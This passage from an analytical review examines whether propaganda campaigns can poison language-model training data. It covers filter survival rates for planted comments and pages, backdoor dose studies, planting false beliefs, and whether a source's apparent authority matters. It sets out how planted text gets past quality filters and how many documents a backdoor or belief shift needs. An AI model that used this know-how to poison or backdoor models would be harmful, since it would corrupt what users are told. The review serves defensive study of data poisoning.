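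| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction software keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The pass rates of the three filter stages multiply to about 0.055, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. In the backdoor experiment, 250 planted documents were enough. Getting that many into the corpus at this rate would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,500 would have comments. The paper's introduction gives the probability as 0.15% without explaining the difference. At that rate, the number of attempts would fall to about 167,000.

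The estimate has larger uncertainties than that. A page with comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment software, only 23% of which accepted posts without an account. If that share also applied to the main sample, the inclusion probability would be about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take more than 800,000 attempts. On the other hand, counting pages with comments probably misses open forms that nobody has used yet.

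The researchers acknowledge that websites may have defences against automated posting that don't show in a saved page. All the sampled pages were also already in the crawl, so the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the crawler returns after a comment goes up and before a moderator deletes it.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But a campaign would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. In a release of 2.3 billion pages, it would have to post on nearly 80 million.

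### From comments to a campaign's own pages

Pravda can publish on its own sites without outside approval, and the 40,000 pages are already in the archive, so the estimate only has to account for the filters. If all the pages were in English and otherwise passed at the rates in the table, about 13.6% would survive, or 5,400 pages.

That is a very rough guide, because the filters score whole pages and a 37-word comment is usually a small part of one. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The scores therefore depended mostly on text that the attacker did not write, but on a Pravda page the campaign supplies all the text. A competent translation of a TASS report would probably pass more often than the average web page, and a two-line Telegram post less often.

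Duplicates matter more for Pravda too. Graf and colleagues' deduplication step made no difference to their result, probably because a small sample from one crawl contains few copies. Deduplication had a very large effect on the real corpus. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models trained on Dolma 3, rules and the language filter reduced 252.6 billion pages from 104 crawls to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced these to 9.7 billion.

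When the developers found near-identical pages, they kept the most recently crawled one. For a Pravda article, that copy could be from Pravda, the outlet that first published it or an unrelated site, so searching the finished corpus for Pravda's domains might miss the text.

A page that passes the filters can enter training more than once. In an example in *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. Inclusion probability doesn't capture this, because two planted pages can both get into a corpus while the model trains on one seven times as often as on the other.

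### What a quality filter measures

Many quality filters score a page by how closely it resembles text the developer has chosen as good. The developer trains a small classifier to tell these good examples from ordinary web pages, which serve as the bad ones. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced a widely used filter of this kind, describes scoring every page with the classifier and setting the cut-off at a chosen percentile.

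Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write out what an ideal classifier of this kind would compute. For a document x, the score is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is how likely such a document is among the good examples, and p_web(x) is how likely it is among ordinary web pages. The formula has no term for truth. A false document gets a lower score only if its wording makes it less typical of the good examples or more typical of the web in general. In their experiments, training on the top-scoring pages improved results on tests but didn't always make the model better at predicting the good examples themselves. They conclude that these filters mostly work by removing noise, and that what the filters call quality is close to similarity of style or subject.

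The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the examples included Wikipedia and books. The Dolma 3 developers used instructions with model answers, chatbot conversations, and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Their filter gives high scores to pages that resemble a helpful answer, a style somewhat different from that of a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

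*Gaperon* (2025) shows that a document's form can strongly affect its classifier score. The researchers hid 35 documents containing test questions among nearly 100,000 web pages and ranked them with several classifiers. The DataComp-LM classifier placed every question from two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, in the top 5%.

FineWeb-Edu is a stricter selection from FineWeb. A large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to reproduce the ratings. This method comes closer to judging content, but it doesn't check facts either. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and calls that only a proxy for how models later perform on tests.

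### Whether well-written falsehoods pass

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing truthfulness directly, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With that many articles, a gap of little more than two percentage points anywhere in the distribution of scores would have been significant, so any difference is very small.

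The test shows that the filter would not have kept disreputable news sites out of a corpus. It doesn't show how the filter would score a true and a false version of the same story, because the ratings were for outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes plenty of accurate articles. An article's subject affected its score far more than its outlet's reliability did. Among opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and other features. Political propaganda would presumably also score higher because of its subject.

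*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests how style affects three educational classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's. It compares 100,000 web pages with Wikipedia-style versions meant to carry the same information. The average score rose on all three classifiers, from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu and by slightly more for the others. At the usual cut-off of 3, the classifiers accepted 5% to 7% of the restyled pages after rejecting the originals.

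Restyling alone therefore didn't get most of the rejected pages past the classifiers. But a few per cent of a web crawl is a great many pages, and some of the classifiers' leniency may come from the ratings they were trained on. On 100 pages chosen because restyling had changed their scores the most, human raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a language model like the one whose ratings were used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

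Neither study used planted claims, and no published experiment seems to have compared how many pages from Pravda, a cloned newspaper and ordinary news sites survive the same filters. On the available evidence, well-written mimicry is likely to pass more often than badly translated flooding, but the difference comes from the quality of the writing, so a flooding campaign that republishes fluent news agency reports could do just as well as a cloned newspaper. An investigator who has saved a campaign's pages can test this for a particular corpus by running the corpus's published filters on those pages and on genuine news articles for comparison.

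### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements sold through automated networks, another way to put text on somebody else's page, don't reach training corpora. They examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 crawled pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but three-quarters held the advertisement in a separate frame that text extraction cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it Google's topic suggestions or stray code.

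They deliberately excluded sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes like any other text. Llama's near-perfect reproduction of the CGTN announcement showed that paid press releases also behave differently from automated advertisements.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of hostile text into pages that had passed all the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

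| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger phrase | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger phrase | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a passage's wording but keeps its meaning. It therefore destroys most backdoors, which depend on an exact phrase, and leaves about two-thirds of the claims intact. The harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but without the trigger, a model usually had no backdoor to learn.

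Rewriting may still weaken a claim that survives. Only 34.3% of the pages kept both the claim and its question-and-answer format, and claims without that format had almost no effect on the larger models after instruction tuning. But rewriting can also make a claim look more respectable. Once an anonymous comment about two car makers reads like a sentence from Wikipedia, a person checking the corpus or a model trained on it has little evidence of its source.

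### How far the estimate applies to other corpora

Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's filters, and another corpus made from the same crawl could give a very different result. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's developers used rules and a language filter but no quality classifier. If those steps removed the same share of pages as Dolma 3's do, a planted comment would have about a 0.28% chance of inclusion. FineWeb-Edu keeps only 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which would reduce the probability to about 0.025%. These figures assume that pages with comments pass at the average rate, which nobody has checked, but they show that the choice of filter alone could change the probability more than tenfold.

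Commercial developers may differ even more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, an AI company, started with 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers, extracted the text with its own software, and wrote separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English. Reflection also tested the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages that its developers had chosen to expose mistakes and labelled good or bad by hand. Given a good page and a bad one, the DataComp-LM classifier would rank the good one higher 65% of the time, FineWeb-Edu's 52% and Reflection's own 91% (chance would give 50%). On a sample of ordinary web pages, with a language model's labels as the reference, the figures were about 60%, 66% and 95%.

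Reflection's rules and classifier kept about 14% of its deduplicated general English text, close to the 13.6% implied by the Dolma 3 figures for English pages, though Reflection counted tokens and Graf and colleagues counted pages. But classifiers rate pages so differently that two developers can discard the same share of the web and keep quite different pages. A planted article could easily be in one corpus and not the other.

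Common Crawl is also only a stand-in for the crawlers that large AI companies run. Those crawlers may visit other sites, return more often or run JavaScript. One that runs JavaScript could collect the Glassbridge articles missing from Common Crawl's copies. For a commercial model whose developer discloses neither its crawler nor its filters, an investigator can run a campaign's pages through several published pipelines and report the range of results, but the true figure may lie outside that range.

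## How many planted documents change a model

Even if a few thousand of a campaign's pages pass a developer's filters, they may be too few to change the model. The number needed depends on the kind of change. The much-quoted figure of 250 documents comes from experiments on backdoors. An operation like Pravda would want to shift a model's beliefs, and the evidence on that is thinner and harder to reduce to one figure.

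### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) arrived at that number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers use to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The largest of these were trained on 260 billion tokens.

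The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

To measure whether the backdoor worked, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is very high for gibberish. An increase of 50 meant visibly garbled output. With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the backdoor failed, so the threshold for this behaviour is between 100 and 250 documents.

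The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier work had mostly measured planted text as a percentage of the training data, which implied that an attacker would need far more of it to affect a large model. Souly and colleagues found that the effect depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on the percentage. They trained the other half of the models, all of the two smaller sizes, on half or twice the usual amount of text. This also made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on model and corpus growing together.

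The researchers can only partly explain this. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. The researchers also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text. They further trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and it needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same update. Otherwise, the result again depended on the number of poisoned examples, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot on a fixed number of poisoned examples mixed with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones.

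Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching partly because these very simple behaviours can be measured without further training. They did not put their pretrained models through assistant training, so the experiment doesn't show that the backdoors would persist in a chatbot. They also left open whether more complicated behaviours need more planted documents.

Zhang and colleagues had already found that their version of the gibberish backdoor survived assistant training when poisoned text made up 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about a million tokens.

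In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor meant to make an agent, a model that can operate a computer, run an attacker's command. They then gave the models a full course of clean training as agents. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of test prompts. That figure is generous because it counts a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command. It also comes from a single training run.

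Those 2,500 documents were about 200 tokens each, so they contained only slightly more text than the 250 that reliably produced gibberish, yet they had almost no effect. When Hu and colleagues used 200 times as much text, the rate for the same kind of trigger averaged 10.5%. So 250 documents isn't a general threshold even for backdoors.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also covers gibberish and language switching, in models of four sizes. Its scaling curves measure general damage, based on how well the models predict clean text, so they can't be used to check a count of the documents needed to make a trigger work.

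### Why a false claim meets more resistance

With enough training, a language model's predictions approach the frequencies in its data. Suppose the training text completes a statement falsely F times and truthfully T times. A model that matched those frequencies exactly would give the false version a probability of

p(false) = F / (F + T)

An attacker chooses a trigger phrase because it is rare. If no clean document contains it, T is zero and the formula gives 1, however many clean tokens the training data contains. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern, and 250 were enough to teach it to output gibberish.

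Training data usually includes text that contradicts a planted claim about the world. If 250 articles say that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and 250,000 attribute it to Russian forces, the formula gives the false version a probability of 0.1%. If the corpus and its accurate coverage both double, the propagandist has to double the number of false articles to maintain that probability. The dose for a contested claim is therefore best measured as the planted text's share of all text on the subject.

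The formula is a simplification, since it ignores wording, the order of training and any difference in how strongly each source influences a model. It still helps explain why the experiment does not show that 250 articles can make a model believe a story, though it is commonly read that way. The 250 documents contained no claims about the world, and no other text contradicted them. Users who did not type the trigger would find no new belief in the finished models.

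An invented story about an unknown person lies between the two cases. When Russian state media first reported the death of Jepp Hansen, nothing online denied it, so T was close to zero and a fairly small number of articles might have been enough. However, the model would have to generalise from news articles to the many ways people can ask about a dead pilot. The gibberish experiment can't show how many articles that would take, because its trigger always has the same wording.

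### Experiments that tried to change beliefs

Zhang and colleagues tested planted beliefs only at their highest dose, 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. They used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They planted short conversations in which an assistant gave the desired answer, which was always wrong for the factual comparisons. After assistant training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did.

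All 100 comparisons appear to have shared one model's allowance of planted text, which would give each about a million tokens, a lot for one claim. If the effect depends on the share of planted text in the training data, reaching 0.1% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take 15 million articles of 1,000 tokens each. Pravda had published about a quarter as many by April 2025, across all the subjects it covers.

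Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that a much smaller share also had an effect. They replaced 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm.

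The small percentage is a share of the whole corpus. The misinformation concerned selected medical topics, so its share of the text on those topics was presumably far higher. Harmful answers rose only modestly, and neither account suggests that the models absorbed all of the misinformation. But general test scores did not change, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

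Graf and colleagues give the most detailed figures on dose. For each of three brand comparisons, they wrote 60 questions and answers, used 40 to poison the training text and kept 20 for testing. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, their largest base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the planted brand 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model, a shift of 11.2 percentage points. After instruction tuning, the shift was 2.3 points.

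Some effect probably remained after tuning. A shift of 2.3 points could easily be chance with so few test questions, but the tuned models shifted in the same direction in all 15 combinations of model size and poisoning rate that the researchers tried with this format. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the amount of poison no longer made much difference after tuning, since a hundred times as much left a shift of 2.6 points.

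Graf and colleagues report planted text as a percentage of the training data. Each model received about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the same percentage means more planted text for a larger model. When the percentages are converted into tokens, similar amounts of planted text moved two models of different sizes by similar amounts. The 65-million-parameter model moved by 9.5 points after about 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model moved by 11.1 points after about 284,000, although its corpus was 11 times as large. At around 2.7 million planted tokens, the two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

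For these base models, the amount of planted text predicts the shift much better than its share of the corpus does, as it did for the gibberish backdoor. This may be because hardly anything on the web compares Citroën with Renault on rural roads, so a larger corpus added little text that competed with the planted text.

At the lowest rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training text contained about 520,000 planted tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length the researchers used. They estimate that 0.13% of attempted comments end up in a corpus, so someone would have to try to comment on about 8 million pages to plant that many. The figure of 190,000 attempts is for planting a backdoor's 250 documents. Graf and colleagues' own experiment on preferences used about 40 times as many documents, and the effect almost disappeared after tuning.

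### When true statements compete with false ones

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. Some passages gave the correct answer and others a plausible wrong one, in styles that ranged from encyclopedia entries to social media posts. They varied the share of false passages and then asked the models about the facts.

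When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the text was false, and to above 55% when at least 90% was false, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's opening summary reports flips of "over 55%" for false shares of 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that only for the two highest shares.

Between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither option. Of the rest, roughly 7% to 14% gave the false answer when a tenth of the text was false, rising to 36% to 51% when half was false. These figures are close to what the frequency formula predicts.

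The experiment can also be roughly compared with the number 250. The full dataset has about 700 short passages per fact. If the 52 facts were typical, an even split gave each one about 350 false passages and 350 true ones. The models still chose the false answer less than a third of the time, even though they were trained on these passages last, with no unrelated text mixed in. In a real campaign against a well-covered fact, the training data would contain far more true text.

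Researchers who want a model to accept one false fact use much more material. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) generated 10,000 documents per fact for synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated documents that all assert a chosen claim. They did not set out to find the minimum number.

### The results in the same units

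The studies use documents of very different lengths, so the table converts each dose into articles of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. The token counts for beliefs are calculated from the published rates and corpus sizes. For the study by Alber and colleagues, the table gives the dose per 100 billion tokens.

| Study and planted behaviour | Share of training text | Planted tokens | Equivalent in articles | Outcome |
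|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish after a trigger, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 420,000 | 420 | Perplexity rose by more than 200, before any assistant training |
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish after a trigger, up to 7 billion | 0.001% | 1 million | 1,000 | Backdoor still worked after assistant training |
| Hu and colleagues: computer command after a trigger, 4 billion | 0.0005% | 500,000 | 500 | Command on 1.4% of prompts, counting any success in 32 attempts, after agent training |
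| Zhang and colleagues: 100 product and factual comparisons, up to 7 billion | 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000, or 1,000 per comparison | Planted answers favoured more often than in clean models, after assistant training |
| Alber and colleagues: medical misinformation | 0.001% | 1 million per 100 billion | 1,000 per 100 billion tokens | Harmful completions up 4.8% |
| Graf and colleagues: one brand preference, 1.3 billion, base model | 0.001% | 520,000 | 520 | Preference for the planted brand up 11.2 points |
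| The same model after instruction tuning | 0.001% | 520,000 | 520 | Preference up 2.3 points |
| Churina and colleagues: 52 false facts against true ones, up to 7 billion | 50% of the added text | About 600,000 | About 600, or 12 per fact | False answer given 27% to 33% of the time |

Several rows of the table have doses of about half a million tokens, and their outcomes range from a nearly perfect backdoor to a preference that tuning almost erased, so no single dose separates safe from unsafe. Beliefs don't always need more text than backdoors. The false facts in the last row took very little text each, because the researchers trained finished models on almost nothing else. Backdoors and beliefs differ more clearly in the strength of the result. A modest dose can produce a backdoor that works almost every time, while a similar amount of text aimed at a belief usually only makes the model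 more likely to express it.

The outcomes are hard to compare. The brand experiments measure which of two prewritten answers a model assigns the higher probability, and a model can slightly favour an answer that it would never generate on its own. Churina and colleagues examined the text their models wrote, which is closer to what a chatbot's user would see, but those models had just been trained intensively on the planted claims.

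### Model size, repetition and true coverage

Larger models seem to be at least as easy to poison during pretraining as small ones, but it is less clear how size affects whether the poisoning survives later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the most effective backdoor survived later training more often in larger models. At a dose of 0.1%, its success rate rose from 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. With the brand preferences, however, larger models lost more of the effect in tuning.

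One plausible reason is that clean training never contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it. Ordinary instruction data teaches the model how to answer questions, including comparisons, and that may erase a planted preference. The two teams also used different training recipes, and the belief experiments used no model with more than 8 billion parameters. It would be rash to extend either trend to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

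Repeating planted text increases its effect on a model only up to a point. Graf and colleagues built all their planted text for a comparison from the same 40 question-and-answer pairs. In the largest model's corpus, each pair appeared roughly 250 times at the lowest rate and 25,000 times at the highest. Raising the number of planted tokens from about 520,000 to 5.2 million increased the base model's shift from 11.2 to 18.7 points, but another tenfold increase brought it only to 19.0. This suggests that a flooding campaign gains little from adding copies of the same few articles once there are already many, even before deduplication removes some of them. The experiment didn't vary the number of distinct pairs, so it is unknown whether more varied text would have shifted the model further.

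A model's answers can also change suddenly. Churina and colleagues tested their models at intervals during training and found that answers stayed stable for long periods, then switched rapidly to the false one. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after only about 100,000 tokens in total across all 52 facts. An auditor who finds no effect in one version of a model therefore can't assume that slightly more planted text would also have none.

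True coverage does not protect facts as simply as the formula implies. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or dated ones, although their frequency in pretraining might be expected to protect them. The models tested had finished their original pretraining before the false text arrived, so true articles from years earlier could no longer counteract it. True text in the same training mixture seemed to help, since false answers became rarer as its share grew.

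If developers update a model on recent news alone, a campaign that dominates the news on some subject for a few months could have an influence out of proportion to its share of the whole web. Including older, well-sourced text on the same subject should reduce the risk. This is an inference from small models and quiz-style facts, and nobody has shown a campaign influencing a commercial model in this way.

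### Whether only a full retrain removes the effect

Ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models, so DFRLab's statement that a full retrain is the only fix is too strong. Graf and colleagues write only that mitigation "may require" retraining from scratch.

Some backdoors also fade. Zhang and colleagues planted one meant to make models comply with harmful requests. After ordinary safety training, the models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, although the trigger still made their answers odd. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three cases were too few to work out a rule.

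The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Hu and colleagues. Their most effective backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, so a developer could not have relied on routine training to remove it.

Targeted correction might work better for beliefs. Churina and colleagues changed models' answers about established facts with roughly 1.2 million tokens of further training, a tiny amount compared with the original pretraining. A developer who knew which claim had been planted could presumably use true documents in the same way. The team did not test this, and it found that training on false claims damaged the models' commonsense reasoning, so a correction could also have side effects. In a separate test, the team copied internal states from a clean model into a poisoned one while it was answering. This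 restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases, which suggests that much of the damage was confined to particular parts of the network. The method is impractical as a repair because it requires a clean copy of the same model.

A developer can also check a model's answers without changing its weights. Alber and colleagues compared their models' medical statements with a biomedical knowledge graph. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. However, medicine has unusually good reference databases, and there is no equivalent for very recent events in Ukraine.

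A developer needs to know which claim was planted to correct a model's belief in it, and needs to know a backdoor's trigger to remove the backdoor by targeted training. Retraining from scratch doesn't help unless the developer first finds and removes the planted documents from the corpus, because otherwise the new model will learn from them again.

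## Whether models believe a claim more when its source looks reliable

The experiments on dose measured how much planted text it takes to influence a model, but mostly left open whether the text's apparent source matters. People who clone *Der Spiegel* or invent a research institute presumably hope that it does. The case for authority mimicry in training data rests on the hypothesis that models learn during training to give more weight to text that appears to come from a reliable source.

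A Wikipedia article about Cleopatra helps a model predict many other pages about her, and a post on an anonymous forum probably helps less. A model might therefore learn to rely more on text with signs of a reliable source, such as an encyclopedia's tone or a newspaper's name. If so, a false claim with those signs would change the model's answers more than the same claim without them.

*Source trust* is a model's tendency to accept a claim more readily because of where it appears to come from. It could affect how much a document influences the model during training or how readily a chatbot repeats a retrieved page when answering a question, but evidence for one effect isn't evidence for the other.

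### The experiment with two tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, to test the hypothesis about training. They used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, such as when the person was born and what they did. In most of the training text, they replaced the person's name with a random string, or alias. Short definitions linked aliases to real names, and each began with a tag, which was another random string.

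1. In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions together with questions and answers. A definition with the reliable tag stated that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the answers agreed that xyz was a queen. A definition with the unreliable tag stated that "abc" was Socrates, but the answers about abc described somebody else, who had lived in Britain.
2. In the second stage, they trained it on new definitions alone. One with the reliable tag linked "bgn" to Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag linked "qwe" to Marie Curie. Both were correct this time, but there were no questions and answers from which the model could learn that.
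3. They then asked the model about the new aliases.

When answering questions, the model treated bgn as Darwin more often than it treated qwe as Curie. The tags meant nothing in themselves, and the researchers drew new ones for each of 20 runs, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The model predicted the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had apparently learned both, but it used the definitions with the reliable tag more when answering questions.

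Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and show their size only in graphs. The differences were larger when they asked the model directly who an alias stood for, although it got fewer of these questions right. They first noticed the differences in models with 1 billion parameters, and found that they grew with model size. The differences also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and when the two training stages were merged into one, which is closer to how pretraining works.

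Other variations make the effect look more fragile. It appeared only when the real name came last in the definition, so rearranging three words could remove it. The paper also reports a replication in T5, a model with a different design, but according to its appendix, it isn't clear what happened in one T5 test, and neither the main effect nor the effect of the tags seems to be present in another.

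The effect also weakened as the researchers increased the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update), and it nearly disappeared when one batch held almost all the data. Accuracy fell too, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Developers pretrain large models in big batches, but each batch is still a tiny part of the corpus, so it is unclear whether the effect would also be weaker in commercial models.

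### Why a tag might change what a model learns

Nobody has settled why the effect occurs. One suggestion is that the model learned to read the reliable tag as "is" and the unreliable one as "isn't". That would explain the effect if the definition were in the prompt when the model answered, but here the model had only its weights. In a plain-language post with the same title as the paper (2024), Krasheninnikov points out that the tags' meanings don't by themselves explain why training on the definitions would have different effects depending on the tag.

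The team also tested whether the model stores both kinds of definition and retrieves only the reliable ones when it answers. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, which tag an alias had appeared with. The classifier failed in the main experiment, so the model probably wasn't retrieving the tag before answering.

The explanation with the most support concerns gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which training on an example would move the model's weights. If the gradients for a definition and for a question about the same person point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. The researchers averaged the similarity over all the people and questions in a group:

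alignment = average of cos(gradient of definition, gradient of question)

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the average cosine was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. A distance-based measure showed no such difference, or possibly the opposite. The researchers think the distance result differed because the gradients for reliable definitions were larger.

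### What an imitator could gain

The reliable tag stands for anything that regularly accompanies accurate text. An earlier version of the paper, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, explicitly extends the idea to text that only appears to come from an authoritative source. A cloned newspaper would carry the real outlet's name and journalistic style, so the model would learn a false story in the same way it had come to learn the outlet's true ones.

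One variation of the experiment comes close to testing this by making the tags imperfect, so that some definitions with the reliable tag were false and some with the unreliable tag were true. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the tags made no difference. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than true definitions with the unreliable one. It did so even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

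This resembles the mix of real news and planted stories on the CopyCop sites, but a random string at the start of every sentence is a far clearer signal than a newspaper's name somewhere in an article. In their discussion, Krasheninnikov and colleagues name poisoning as a risk, because a model might learn to treat misleading text as reliable if it is widespread and consistent. They did not plant a claim about the world or use realistic web pages, and they describe all their datasets as toy data.

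Another result makes the advantage of mimicry less certain. In the second stage, the researchers gave some new definitions a third tag that the model had never been trained on. When they asked directly who the aliases stood for, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they merged the two stages. At least on the direct questions, the model seems to have learned to discount an unreliable source without learning to favour a reliable one over an unfamiliar one. If so, a propagandist would gain by not looking like a known source of falsehoods, but an invented newspaper might work as well as a cloned one.

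### Changing the names in false documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic test, with a larger model and ordinary prose. It studied how deeply models accept false facts taught through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The experiments mostly used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chatbot model, and implanted one fact at a time from a set of 24. Some were quite plausible, such as a wrong version of a recent golf story, and others were absurd, such as a law of gravity based on the cube of the distance.

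For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model used this description to generate about 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, averaging around 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained the model on both. They put the same marker before every synthetic document so that the model would be less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

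To see whether a model had accepted a false fact, researchers asked about it directly, including in multiple-choice questions, and also tested the belief indirectly. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write software for a smart oven. The researchers also told models that their training had included something false, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The beliefs mostly survived, except for those in the more absurd facts.

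Slocum and colleagues then had a language model revise the finished documents to make four versions. One attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility. The fourth replaced technical language with lay language.

The first three versions worked equally well, so attributing a claim to a famous institution had no visible advantage over attributing it to an invented one or to nobody. Rewriting the documents in lay language lowered belief on some tests, especially one that gave the model highly technical descriptions of the true and the false fact. The researchers warn that this revision altered the documents more than changing the names did, and often made them more generic. The model may have learned less from the vaguer documents, or it may have done worse because the test's vocabulary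 no longer matched its training.

Other features mattered more. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story in places, mentioned the false fact only vaguely and had blanks where names should have been. Removing the contradictions and stating the fact more directly each raised belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic raised it much less.

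The variety of documents had little effect on direct questions but a large effect on indirect tasks such as the smart oven. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. On this evidence, the claim in a planted document and how plausible it already is to the model matter much more than the document's named source.

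### Why both results can hold

The two experiments look contradictory, but they varied different things.

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
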